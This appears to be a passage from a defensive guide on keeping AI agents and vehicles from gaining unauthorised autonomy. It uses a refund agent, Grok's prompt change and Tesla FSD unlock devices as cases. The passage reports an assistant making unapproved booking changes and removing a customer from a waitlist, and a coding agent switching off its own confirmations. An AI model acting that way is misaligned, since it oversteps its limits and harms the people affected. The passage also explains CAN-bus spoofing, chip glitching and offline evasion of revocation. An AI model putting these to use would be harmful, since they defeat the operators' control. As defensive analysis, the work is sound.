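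Each of the agent's commits (saved changes) is signed, names the developer who requested it as co-author, and links to a log of the session. A reviewer can therefore see who started the work and how the agent did it. These records don't ensure that the reviewer reads the code carefully, and the rule against self-approval fails if one person controls two accounts.

### Dual authorisation and the change to Grok's prompt

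Dual authorisation means that a change takes effect only after two people have approved it. Unlike separation of duties, which assigns people different steps, it requires two people to make the same decision. In NIST's wording, as reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both people must be qualified to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved. A second approver who doesn't understand the setting adds little protection.

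A change to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrates what can happen without an enforced second approval. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change had circumvented its review process.

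The prompt change altered what Grok wrote, but nothing in xAI's account suggests that it increased Grok's autonomy by adding an action or removing an approval requirement. However, one person could apparently change the live system without a second person's approval, which is the same control that protects a refund limit. If the refund agent's limit were as poorly protected as that prompt, one employee could raise it from £50 to £5,000.

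xAI had a review process, so writing another policy would not have been enough. The live system has to reject any prompt that lacks two valid approvals for its exact text, and nobody's everyday account should be able to write to it directly. xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, but gave no technical details of how the change had got through or who had made it. (Grok blamed a "rogue employee" in a reply to a user, but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what happened inside the company.)

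The company also began publishing Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These measures can reveal a bad change after it has taken effect, if the published prompt is the one in use, but they don't prevent it.

Reviewing the prompt alone would also have missed other ways to alter the model's instructions. In July 2025, Grok produced responses with Nazi references, and its developers blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Their account doesn't establish whether anyone had reviewed that update, but it shows that the approval rule has to cover every file and program that can alter the model's instructions, including code that adds text to the prompt.

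Two approvers can also collude. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty among staff, which makes lasting collusion harder. NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second approver when public safety requires an immediate response. As with signing keys, requiring two approvers is much less useful if one attack can compromise both accounts.

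The retailer can avoid much of the delay by requiring two people only when a change widens R or the agent's autonomy. Any manager on duty could lower the refund limit or stop the agent without a second person's approval. A mistaken stop would annoy customers, but it wouldn't pay a fraudulent refund. Switching off logging or deleting log entries should also require two people because, although neither changes R or H, either could hide a later change. NIST's catalogue includes an option to require dual authorisation for moving or deleting audit records (Tenable, *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*).

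### Temporary elevation

Rights needed for only a few minutes often last for years because nobody remembers to remove them. Temporary elevation avoids this by granting extra rights for a short period and then withdrawing them automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and revoking elevated rights as soon as the work is finished.

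Suppose a manufacturer recalls a £70 coffee machine on a Friday afternoon. The retailer expects hundreds of refund requests over the weekend, far more than its employees can approve by hand. It could raise the agent's limit as follows:

1. Request: the team leader asks for a £70 limit, for this coffee machine only, until 09:00 on Monday.
2. Reason: she includes the manufacturer's recall notice, so that the head of customer service can check it.
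3. Fresh authentication: the head of customer service logs in again with a security key before approving, so that nobody can approve the request from a computer she has left unlocked.
4. Expiry: the IT administrator receives the right to edit this limit for ten minutes, logs in again and applies the approved value.
5. Automatic return: at 09:00 on Monday, the limit goes back to £50 without anyone having to act.

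The procedure grants two temporary rights, one to the administrator and one to the agent, and each needs its own expiry. If only the administrator's right expired, the agent could keep the higher limit indefinitely.

It is safer to keep £50 as the permanent limit and store £70 as an exception with an end time than to rely on a program to restore the £50 limit on Monday, because that program might crash. The policy check reads the clock whenever it receives a refund request and ignores the exception once the end time has passed. The retailer therefore has to stop the agent from changing the clock on the server that runs the check.

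An agent can reasonably ask for temporary elevation if it can't complete a task, but it shouldn't be able to grant the request or choose who reviews it. Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue. If the team leader asks for the same exception every Friday, the retailer should change the permanent limit through the normal procedure or find out why the agent keeps reaching it.

### Emergency access

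Sometimes the people who should approve a change are unavailable. In its account-management rules, NIST accepts that an organisation may activate an emergency account without its normal authorisation process, and includes a control that automatically disables such accounts after a set period. NIST distinguishes these from accounts of last resort, which stay available permanently for use when, for example, the network is down. It also lists emergency accounts among the types that an organisation may wish to prohibit because of their risk.

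An emergency account is risky because it lets one person act alone when nobody is watching. The retailer can limit this risk by restricting what the account can do. If the refund agent starts paying some customers twice on a Saturday night, the engineer on call needs to stop the agent, revoke its credentials or restore the last approved settings. She doesn't need to raise a limit, attach a tool or switch off the log, so the emergency account should not let her do so.

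Using the emergency account should immediately alert several people, including someone outside the IT department. On the next working day, someone who didn't use the account should compare the log with the engineer's explanation and confirm that the account has closed. Knowing that this review will happen gives employees a reason not to invent an emergency, although the review can't prevent misuse.

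Some emergencies require giving the agent more authority. If a fault in the refund system leaves thousands of customers without money they are owed, the retailer may want its agent to pay larger sums quickly. It can prepare by having two people approve a limited exception in advance, such as refunds up to £100 for four hours. The engineer could activate that exception but not create a wider one.

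### When strict procedures lead to shared accounts

If approval takes two days, staff will look for a quicker way, much as Claude Code's users wrote broad rules to avoid its prompts. The head of customer service might give her password to the team leader before going on holiday, so that routine requests don't pile up. The team leader can then propose a limit and approve it herself. The log shows two names for a decision that one person made. This is worse than an openly recorded exception because the auditor has no reason to question the approval.

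NIST requires organisations that use shared accounts to have a process for changing the password when someone leaves the group. Changing the password keeps former members out but doesn't show which current member acted. Security keys are harder to share casually than passwords, but an employee can still leave one in a drawer for colleagues.

The better remedy is to make the proper approval route fast enough to use. The retailer can name two deputies who may approve limits in their own names, and reserve the procedure for the few changes that widen an agent's authority or autonomy. Correcting a spelling mistake on the refund page doesn't need the same approvals as connecting a payment tool. The retailer should also measure how long approvals take, and treat it as a security problem if most requests wait until the next day.

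The log may also show signs that people are sharing login credentials, such as a proposal and its approval coming from the same computer within 20 seconds, or an approval by somebody who was on holiday. Both are worth asking about, but neither proves misconduct, since two colleagues may have been sitting together and the person on holiday may have logged in remotely.

### Detecting a changed setting

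The retailer must also assume that somebody will eventually change a setting without permission. To detect this, it needs a record that neither the agent nor its administrators can alter. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries.

The harness and the refund service can send their log entries to a separate computer that accepts additions but no edits. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it. If somebody changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An attacker who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the auditor should regularly save the latest one somewhere else. An alarm has to sound if entries stop arriving, because an attacker may find it easier to switch off logging than to falsify entries.

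A log records changes made through the normal functions, but somebody may edit the database directly or use a function that doesn't write an entry. The retailer can detect these changes by comparing the live settings with an approved copy. For the refund agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Setting | Approved | Live | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit without approval | £50 | £500 | Suspend the agent and alert the engineer on call |
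| Tools | Read orders, issue refunds | The same | None |
| Hash of the system prompt | Matches the approved text | Different | Suspend the agent and alert the engineer on call |
| Active refund agents | 3 | 4 | Block the unknown agent |
| Limit on one supplier's products | £50 | £0 | Ask whether somebody lowered it deliberately |

The last row gets a gentler response because somebody may have lowered the limit to stop a fraud. If a program restored the limit to £50, the fraud could resume.

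The fourth row checks for unauthorised agents, which a comparison of the approved agents' settings might miss. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the running agents, and denying access to any unregistered agent.

The comparison program needs its own account, with permission to read the settings but not to change them. It should read the values in use from the running harness and refund service, since a file may contain £50 while the service still has £500 in memory. The approved copy must be stored where no administrator of the refund agent can change it alone. Otherwise, an administrator could change both copies and the comparison would find no difference. An attacker might also raise the limit and lower it again between two checks, so the retailer needs the log as well as the comparison.

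### Revocation and exposure

After detecting an unauthorised change, the retailer has to withdraw the extra authority quickly. How much an attacker can do before then depends on the agent's speed and on how long the right survives:

exposure = actions per minute × minutes until the right stops working

An agent that takes four actions a minute can take 60 if it keeps a right for 15 minutes. If each action is a £50 refund, the retailer can lose £3,000, or £30,000 if the attacker has raised the refund limit to £500. An employee who issues one refund every five minutes would issue only three in the same time, so a response fast enough for a dishonest employee may be far too slow for an agent.

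The 15 minutes might consist of five minutes until the next comparison of settings, four until the engineer responds, and six until the agent's token expires. Buying faster comparison software would therefore shorten only the first of these delays. If the retailer compares settings every minute, suspends the agent automatically and has the refund service check for revocation at every request, the agent might keep the right for one minute, long enough for four actions.

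NIST gives immediate revocation as an example of dynamic privilege management. It contrasts this with systems where a change takes effect only after the user restarts the session. An agent may run for days without restarting, so the retailer can't wait for the session to end before revoking the agent's privileges.

The retailer can also limit the number of actions directly. If the refund service allows no more than one unapproved refund a minute, the agent can make only 15 in the original 15 minutes instead of 60. A cap of £1,000 an hour on all unapproved refunds would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the change until morning, although it would also delay refunds to honest customers on a busy day. Both caps have to be outside the agent's control, and an account that can change the £50 limit should not be able to change either cap.

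The engineer should stop the agent, then revoke its sub-agents' tokens and the credentials that made the change possible, before restoring the approved settings. If she restores the £50 limit while the attacker still has an administrator's credential, the attacker can raise it again. She should also test that the old credentials no longer work, as Cline now does.

Revoking a right doesn't undo changes already made with it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

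For the refund agent, the log should let an employee list every refund issued since the limit changed and check each one, since some will be genuine. The retailer may not be able to recover money that has reached a thief's card, but it can hold unusual refunds for an hour before sending the money. An honest customer would hardly notice the wait, and an employee who discovered the fraud within the hour could cancel the payments.

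## Protecting a system whose owner holds the hardware

The retailer can hold back a suspicious refund because the refund service runs on its own computers, which customers can't open. A carmaker has less control because the computer that enforces its limits is in the owner's garage, and the owner may be the person who wants to lift them. Owners can add or replace parts, and they may lose little if an attempt fails. Once somebody succeeds, they can sell the method as a device, so the next owner needs no technical skill.

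Driving automation is the best-documented case. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance package that can steer, brake and change lanes while the driver watches the road. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving*, Tesla builds the same computer into every car and uses a software lock to disable FSD in countries where the authorities haven't approved it.

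### The devices and Tesla's response

Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes modules costing about €500 that bypass this lock. They plug into the car's Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, the internal network that links its electronic units. A market for them grew after the developer Michal Gapinski demonstrated the method.

The device lifted the regional restriction on FSD, but owners still had to pay Tesla for the software, according to TGRT Haber's *Türkiye'deki Tesla sahiplerine sessiz sedasız müdahale! Farkında bile olmadılar*. It could save buyers money in South Korea, where only US-built Teslas may use FSD. These cost about 20 million won ($13,600) more than Chinese-built ones, the engineering professor Kim Pil-su estimates in The Korea Herald's *More Koreans hack their Tesla as cheaper models locked out of self-driving*.

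The device enlarged R, the set of actions the system can take, by letting the car do new things on public roads. The owner was entitled to use the car but not to approve FSD for those roads.

According to DigitalToday, South Korea's transport ministry announced on 31 March 2026 that Tesla's Korean subsidiary had reported the weakness as a cybersecurity threat. By early April, Tesla was remotely disabling FSD on cars in Europe, China, South Korea and Turkey. Electrek says the company searched the cars' logs for abnormal behaviour, woke the affected cars and returned them to Autopilot, its basic driver assistance. Some owners in China who had paid for FSD received notice of a permanent ban.

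SBS's *국토부, 테슬라 자율주행 무단 활성화 수사 의뢰* reports that attempts to activate Tesla's self-driving software without authorisation fell sharply in South Korea in April, but that some owners kept trying and the ministry asked the police to investigate. The ministry had counted 85 attempts by 28 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode* reports that Seoul police announced on 27 October that they had booked 80 people and seized 21 devices. One suspect, an IT worker, had reportedly built a device using information from GitHub. Edaily's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026) adds that the police have referred the suspects to prosecutors, which is not a conviction.

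### Where the figure of 100,000 comes from

Several reports of Tesla's response include the figure "over 100,000", but they use it differently. In Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move*, it is the number of owners in China who "reportedly installed" such devices. Gear Crushers' *Tesla Disables Hacked FSD as Over 100,000 Cars Use Illegal Mods* also applies it to installations in China, but its headline could suggest that Tesla disabled all of those cars.

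ThreatCluster's *Autoevolution Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, an automated news summary, makes that claim and applies the number to the whole world rather than just China. Sada El-Balad's *بعد اختراق 100 ألف سيارة.. تسلا تتخذ قرارا صارما* (2026) likewise reports that Tesla detected and disabled more than 100,000 cars worldwide. However, TGRT Haber reported on 9 April that only a small number of cars had been affected so far.

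Websites probably turned an estimate of installations in China into a count of disabled cars as they repeated it. The original estimate is also weak because Teslarati gives no source for it. It might include older devices, since CarNewsChina (2025) had described a Chinese market in cheaper modules the previous July. It is well established that Tesla disabled FSD on some cars in several countries, but the number of cars is uncertain.

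The evidence that Tesla later restored access is also thin. *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), published by the Tesla accessory seller BASENOR, relies on a single post of 28 August by Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that promotes FSD. Tesla had made no public statement. Some restoration is plausible, because Tesla had told drivers in its notice that a later software update might re-enable some features, but one post doesn't establish a change of policy.

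### Why a false message was enough

A car contains many small computers that share information over a bus. For example, one unit reports the speed of the wheels, and the brakes, the dashboard and the driver assistance all use it. On an ordinary CAN bus, every unit receives every message. Each message has a number that indicates what kind of information it contains, but no proof of who sent it. This works well as long as every unit on the bus comes from the carmaker.

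Suppose the driving computer turns on a function when it receives a message that the car is in an approved country. An added device can send the same message:

carmaker's unit → "approved country" → driving computer

added device → "approved country" → driving computer

The driving computer cannot tell the two apart. Accounts differ on what the Tesla devices signalled. Carscoops reports that they made the car act as if it were somewhere that allowed FSD, while DonanımHaber's *Tesla, Türkiye’de yasa dışı FSD kullanan araçlara gizlice müdahale etti* describes signals that imitated the presence of the feature. In both accounts, the device signalled a state that Tesla had never granted, and the car treated the signal as permission.

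### Authenticated messages

The direct repair is to make units prove that a message is genuine. The carmaker gives the sender and the receiver the same secret key, and the sender attaches a short code that it computes from the key, the message and a counter:

code = MAC(key, message, counter)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver computes the code itself and rejects the message if its result doesn't match the code sent with the message. An added device without the key can't produce the right code. It could record a genuine message and resend it, but the receiver would reject it because the message's counter value would be out of date.

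Older cars have little room for the code, because a classic CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data. A three-byte code has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible values. A device making 1,000 random guesses a second would get one message accepted in less than five hours on average. The receiver therefore has to slow down or raise an alarm after a few wrong codes. Newer versions of the bus have room for longer codes.

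Authentication also makes repairs harder. A replacement part needs the right key before the car will accept its messages, so whoever controls the keys can decide which garages may fit the part. A code also only proves which unit sent a message. If a unit works out which country the car is in from satellite signals and somebody feeds it false signals, it will send a false location with a valid code.

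The carmaker can avoid relying on the location message by issuing a signed permission for each car. The permission would state the car, the function, the country of registration and an expiry date. Since only the carmaker has the signing key, it doesn't matter which unit delivers the permission or whether the bus is secure. The permission resembles the unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. A device could still tamper with other messages, such as those reporting whether the driver is holding the wheel, so the bus needs protection too.

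### Secure start-up and keys in the owner's hands

An owner who can replace the driving computer's software can remove the check on permissions. Secure start-up is meant to prevent this. When the computer starts, it runs a small program that the manufacturer has permanently stored in the chip. This program checks the carmaker's signature on the next program before running it, and each later program checks the one after it in the same way. If a signature is wrong, the computer stops or starts a recovery version.

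Secure boot applies the same signature check as a signed update, but repeats it at every start, so it also catches software changed directly in the car's storage. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the €500 devices, because they may work by sending false messages to genuine Tesla software, which would pass every signature check.

The checks also depend on the chip working as designed, and the owner has physical access to it. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2023 researchers used a hardware flaw in the AMD processor of Tesla's media control unit, the computer behind the touchscreen, to unlock some paid features. They briefly disturbed the processor's power supply so that the processor accepted software it should have rejected. They also extracted a key that the car used to identify itself to Tesla's internal network.

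A device must contain any secret key it uses, so someone who holds the device can try to extract the key by disturbing the chip, measuring it or opening it. This requires hands-on access to the circuit board, so an attacker on the internet can't do it. Carmakers can choose chips that resist these methods, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. An update can't always repair a flaw in the chip itself.

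The research is limited as evidence about driving automation because the touchscreen's computer is separate from the one that drives the car, and the researchers didn't confirm that they could unlock every paid feature. It does show why a carmaker should give every car its own keys. If a million cars shared one key, a single successful laboratory attack could lead to a cheap device that works on all of them. With separate keys, an attacker who extracts one has to repeat the work on the next car, unless the same flaw also allows a quick attack that needs no key.

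### Permissions checked on the maker's server

The carmaker can store the list of authorised FSD users on its own server, where owners can't edit it. A server protects best when it also carries out the action being controlled. The retailer's refund service, for example, can block a payment. A car can't wait for a distant server to make each steering decision, so the driving software has to run in the car, and the server can only send instructions about what to allow.

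One remedy is to leave the driving software out of cars that are not allowed to use it, so that the device has nothing to switch on. The carmaker would then have to test and maintain more versions, and owners would need a large download once their country approved the function. Tesla may have done something similar to owners it had already caught. BASENOR's *Tesla FSD CAN Bus Hack Crackdown* (2026) reports that these owners stopped receiving FSD updates, though this too comes from a post by Whole Mars Catalog.

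If the software is in the car, the server can issue permissions that expire. If each permission lasts seven days and the car renews it whenever it is online, the car can use the function for at most a week after the carmaker revokes permission, even if the owner disconnects it from the internet. If the permission never expired, the owner could avoid revocation by keeping the car offline. This appears to have happened in China. King of Computer Media's *Tesla FSD appears in China to crack the rental industry chain!* (2026) describes unlocked cars for rent at 100 yuan an hour on condition that they stayed offline. The source is weak, but keeping a car offline is an obvious way to try to avoid revocation.

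A short lifetime also affects honest owners, such as someone on a two-week holiday in mountains without a signal. The carmaker can reduce the harm by having only the automated functions expire, so that the owner can still drive the car by hand. The expiry should also take effect only while the car is parked, because a system that stopped steering on a motorway could cause an accident.

### Remote attestation

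Before it renews a permission, the server needs some evidence that the car is still running approved software. Remote attestation is a way for a device to prove this:

1. The server sends the car a random number.
2. A protected chip in the car signs that number together with hashes of the software that the car has started.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved versions.
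4. If they match, the server renews the permission. If not, it refuses, or asks for an inspection.

The random number stops an owner from sending a report saved before the car was modified. But if somebody extracts the chip's signing key, as the researchers did with a different key in 2023, another computer can sign a false report.

Attestation can also miss a device added to the car's bus, because it describes the software and not everything connected to the car. The report would be genuine and the hashes would match even while the device sent false messages. To detect the device, the carmaker would have to include a list of the units on the bus in the report, or look for contradictions, such as a car registered in Seoul that reports an American region. Tesla seems to have looked for such contradictions when it searched its logs.

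The owner also has access to logs stored in the car. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Korean suspects exchanged advice on how to avoid leaving records of activation. A car can send log entries to the server immediately, and the server can treat gaps as suspicious, but a gap may only mean that the car was in an underground car park. With more complete logs, the carmaker also learns more about where its customers go. In South Korea, privacy law prevents the authorities from looking up individual owners to find violations, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국산 테슬라에 허용 안되는 완전자율주행…국내서 ‘몰래 활성화’ 85건 적발*, so the police planned to get their data from Tesla.

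### A hidden mode that reduced the prompts

Sometimes an owner can get round the limit without adding anything, because the carmaker has left a way to do so in its own software. Tesla's driver-assistance systems regularly prompt drivers to show they are paying attention, for example by touching the steering wheel. In effect, the system's continued steering is in H, the set of actions that need a person's approval, and the driver has to renew that approval periodically. Tesla's software contained a hidden configuration, known as "Elon Mode", that reduced or removed the prompts.

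In 2023 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered Tesla to supply information about the mode. In a letter quoted by Electrek, the agency warned that the mode "could lead to greater driver inattention" and failure to supervise Autopilot properly. NHTSA had already acted against add-on devices that defeated the same monitoring.

Engineers have good reasons to want a test mode that turns off prompts to the driver. Someone measuring how a car handles a long motorway may not want to be interrupted. The danger comes from shipping that mode in customers' cars, where someone can then turn off the prompts by changing one value instead of adding a device. Hiding the mode offers little protection, because people take released software apart to see what is in it.

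The carmaker should therefore leave test functions out of the released version instead of only switching them off. It can sign test versions with a separate key that only its own test cars accept, so a leaked copy won't start in a customer's car. If engineers need a test function to find a fault in a customer's car, the server can issue a signed permission that names the car and expires the same day. Before each release, somebody should search the finished software for test functions, since a developer may have forgotten to remove one.

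### Arguments over remote disabling

The main argument for disabling modified cars remotely is that other road users share the risk without having agreed to it. Korean police said that FSD might misread driving conditions or act against the driver's intentions. CarNewsChina describes an owner whose car had two system crashes within two weeks of installing an earlier module, and once wouldn't start. Tesla's service centre blamed the module and billed the owner 4,000 yuan ($560).

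This evidence is limited to a general police statement and one owner's experience. A trade agreement exempts US-built Teslas from Korean certification, so they can legally use FSD on the same Korean roads. The ban on Chinese-built cars therefore doesn't rest on a finding that they drive worse, but nobody has certified FSD on those cars either. A carmaker that ignored known modifications might also find it harder to persuade regulators to approve the system later. In South Korea, Tesla disabled the cars under the vehicle cybersecurity management system, which UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have, according to ZDNet Korea's *국토부, 테슬라 FSD 무단 활성화 수사 의뢰* (2026).

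Owners can reply that Tesla took their money for the function before it could deliver it. Electrek says that some Korean owners of Chinese-built cars had paid more than $6,000 for FSD. Owners have had little success in court so far. SlashGear's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* reports that a Korean court rejected a suit by owners who couldn't use FSD, and that a US appeals court stopped a separate case from going ahead as a class action.

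Electrek thinks Tesla has the right to disable the modified software but questions its power to change a car without the owner's consent or knowledge. It also accuses the company of a double standard, since Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had shared FSD videos by an enthusiast who was apparently using a device to suppress the attention prompts. Neither point makes the bus devices safer, so both are better arguments for a refund than for leaving the function on.

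If few cars are modified, even an accurate test can flag more unmodified cars than modified ones. The Korea Herald puts the number of Teslas in South Korea at 180,684. If exactly 85 of them had a device, a test that found all 85 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would also flag about 181 unmodified cars, or about two in three of all the cars it flagged. The true number of devices may be higher than 85, which would lower that proportion, and Tesla hasn't published the error rate of its detection method.

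A harmless accessory or an unusual repair could look like a forbidden device, and someone who buys a used car may not know what the previous owner did to it. A permanent ban after one automated detection is therefore hard to justify. It would be fairer to switch off only the affected function, tell the owner what the car detected, and restore the function after an inspection finds no device. The owner also needs a way to dispute the result with a person who can look at the logs. But a dishonest owner could remove the device for the inspection and put it back afterwards, so a longer ban makes more sense after a second detection.

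### The remote command as a target

However Tesla uses its power to change cars remotely, an attacker might try to gain that power. An attacker who took over the server could affect every connected car at once. Add-on services create similar risks on a smaller scale. *Teen hacker says he's found way to remotely control 25 Tesla EVs* (Nicholas and Robertson, 2022) reports that David Colombo, then 19, said he had found flaws in third-party software that could let hackers control some functions of the cars whose owners used it. Those owners had let the third-party software send commands to their cars.

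The carmaker can make the disabling command less attractive to steal by restricting what the command can do. It should be able to switch an automated function off but not on, and it should have no effect on manual steering or braking. Before acting on the command, the car should verify the carmaker's signature, check that the command names this particular car, and wait until the car is parked.

Switching off driver assistance in 100,000 cars is a much bigger step than stopping one refund agent, and people who rely on it may find out only when they next set off. The carmaker could let one engineer disable a single car but require two people to approve any command that covers more than, say, 50. The server that signs the commands should also enforce an hourly limit, so that someone with a stolen login can't get round the two-person rule by disabling cars one at a time.

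## What laws, standards and official guidance require

No single law deals with unauthorised increases in an AI system's autonomy. The binding duties come from separate rules on AI, software products, vehicles and weapons, which apply to different people from different dates. For example, a carmaker has to satisfy regulators that it protects its cars' software, while a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can mostly decide for itself which controls to use. Official guidance is more specific about agents, but it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

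### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main security and oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. These are systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as safety components of certain products covered by Annex I. The design duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

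Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". An outsider who exploited a flaw to make a recruitment agent reject candidates without the usual human confirmation would be altering its use. The protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The article lists attacks on training data, models and inputs, but doesn't mention approval settings, credentials or updates.

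The words "third parties" also limit the duty. They cover an outsider who plants text that leads an agent to loosen its own settings, but they don't clearly cover an agent that loosens its settings to finish a task, or an employee who misuses legitimate access.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight suited to each system's risks and level of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, though awareness alone may not prevent approval fatigue.

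The preamble to the EU AI Act comes closest to the rule that a system must not be able to change the controls that govern it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage that calls for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duty of its own, and Article 14 doesn't repeat the phrase.

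Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two-person confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. The rule doesn't cover changes to the system, so one administrator could still lower the score at which the software reports a match.

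Neither article applies yet. The EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that the law postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Once they apply, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*.

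The refund agent would probably stay outside these duties, because paying refunds isn't among the uses in Annex III.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to apply to the refund agent's supplier. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network, and most of its duties fall on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The design requirements in Annex I start on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those requirements unless somebody later modifies them substantially.

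Annex I has requirements for most of the routes to an unauthorised increase:

- **Access:** the product must keep out unauthorised users, through controls such as authentication and access management, and report possible unauthorised access.
- **Commands and configuration:** it must protect data, commands, programs and configuration against changes that the user hasn't authorised, and report any corruption.
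- **External interfaces:** the manufacturer must design the product to limit its attack surface, including its external interfaces.
- **Updates:** the manufacturer must distribute updates securely and, where technically feasible, provide security fixes separately from new functions. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, and the user must be able to turn them off.

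The requirement to separate security fixes from new functions would help a retailer that wants a fix but not the new tool for changing addresses. The manufacturer decides from its own risk assessment how these requirements apply to its product, and must document its reasons.

The rule on configuration is broader than Article 15(5) in one respect, because it applies no matter who makes the change. It would cover a coding agent that switched off its own confirmations, as GitHub Copilot could in 2025, whether or not a stranger had prompted it to. The rule is narrower in another respect, because it covers only changes that the user hasn't authorised. It therefore doesn't require a manufacturer to stop an owner from lifting a limit on his own device. It also doesn't specify which of the retailer's employees may authorise a higher refund limit.

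The Act applies to the supplier if it sells the harness as software in the EU. A retailer that writes an agent only for its own use isn't putting a product on the market, so the Act doesn't cover its agent. It also doesn't cover most services that run entirely on a provider's servers, unless a product needs the service to perform one of its functions.

Some products will come under both the EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system that meets Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. For those products, Annex I may largely determine what Article 15(5) requires in practice.

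### UN Regulations 155 and 156

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars because vehicle law already covers them. UN Regulations 155 (cybersecurity) and 156 (software updates) bind manufacturers that seek vehicle approval in a country that applies them. In the EU, both have been compulsory for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't use this approval system.

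Under Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a certified cybersecurity management system, which is a set of processes for finding and treating risks throughout a vehicle's life. The carmaker must also assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect it against them, and monitor for attacks once the cars are on the road. The assessment must consider the threats listed in an annex, which include false messages, altered configuration, unauthorised hardware added to the car, and staff who misuse their access to the manufacturer's servers. The annex's remedy for false messages is for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives.

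These entries describe the devices that unlocked Tesla's driving software fairly closely, and the devices worked in countries that apply the regulation. This doesn't prove that Tesla broke the regulation. Some of the cars may be older than the requirement, and the regulation requires protection in proportion to risk, not a car that nobody can modify. The regulation did require Tesla to have a process for detecting and responding to such attacks.

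Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering and record which software versions are in each approved vehicle type. It must also determine whether an update would add, alter or enable a function that was absent or disabled when the regulator approved the vehicle. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the regulator.

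This is similar to the earlier comparison of R and R′, but here the regulator is the one who has to consent. It also covers a function that the manufacturer installed but left disabled. However, it governs only the manufacturer's own updates, so Regulation 155 and national traffic law apply if an owner enables the function with an added device.

### US Defense Department Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 sets the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It binds the department's organisations, which pass its requirements on to manufacturers through contracts. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version on 25 January 2023.

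US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", sets the general rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The 2023 version also requires safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised parties. The design must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks or loss of control. The directive's definition of failure includes enemy cyberattacks, false signals and supply chain infiltration.

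The directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. In effect, continuing beyond those limits is in H. After a change to the system, the department must retest it to check that its safety features still work.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exemptions for some defensive systems. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, because it is a policy, not a statute.

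### The Five Eyes guidance

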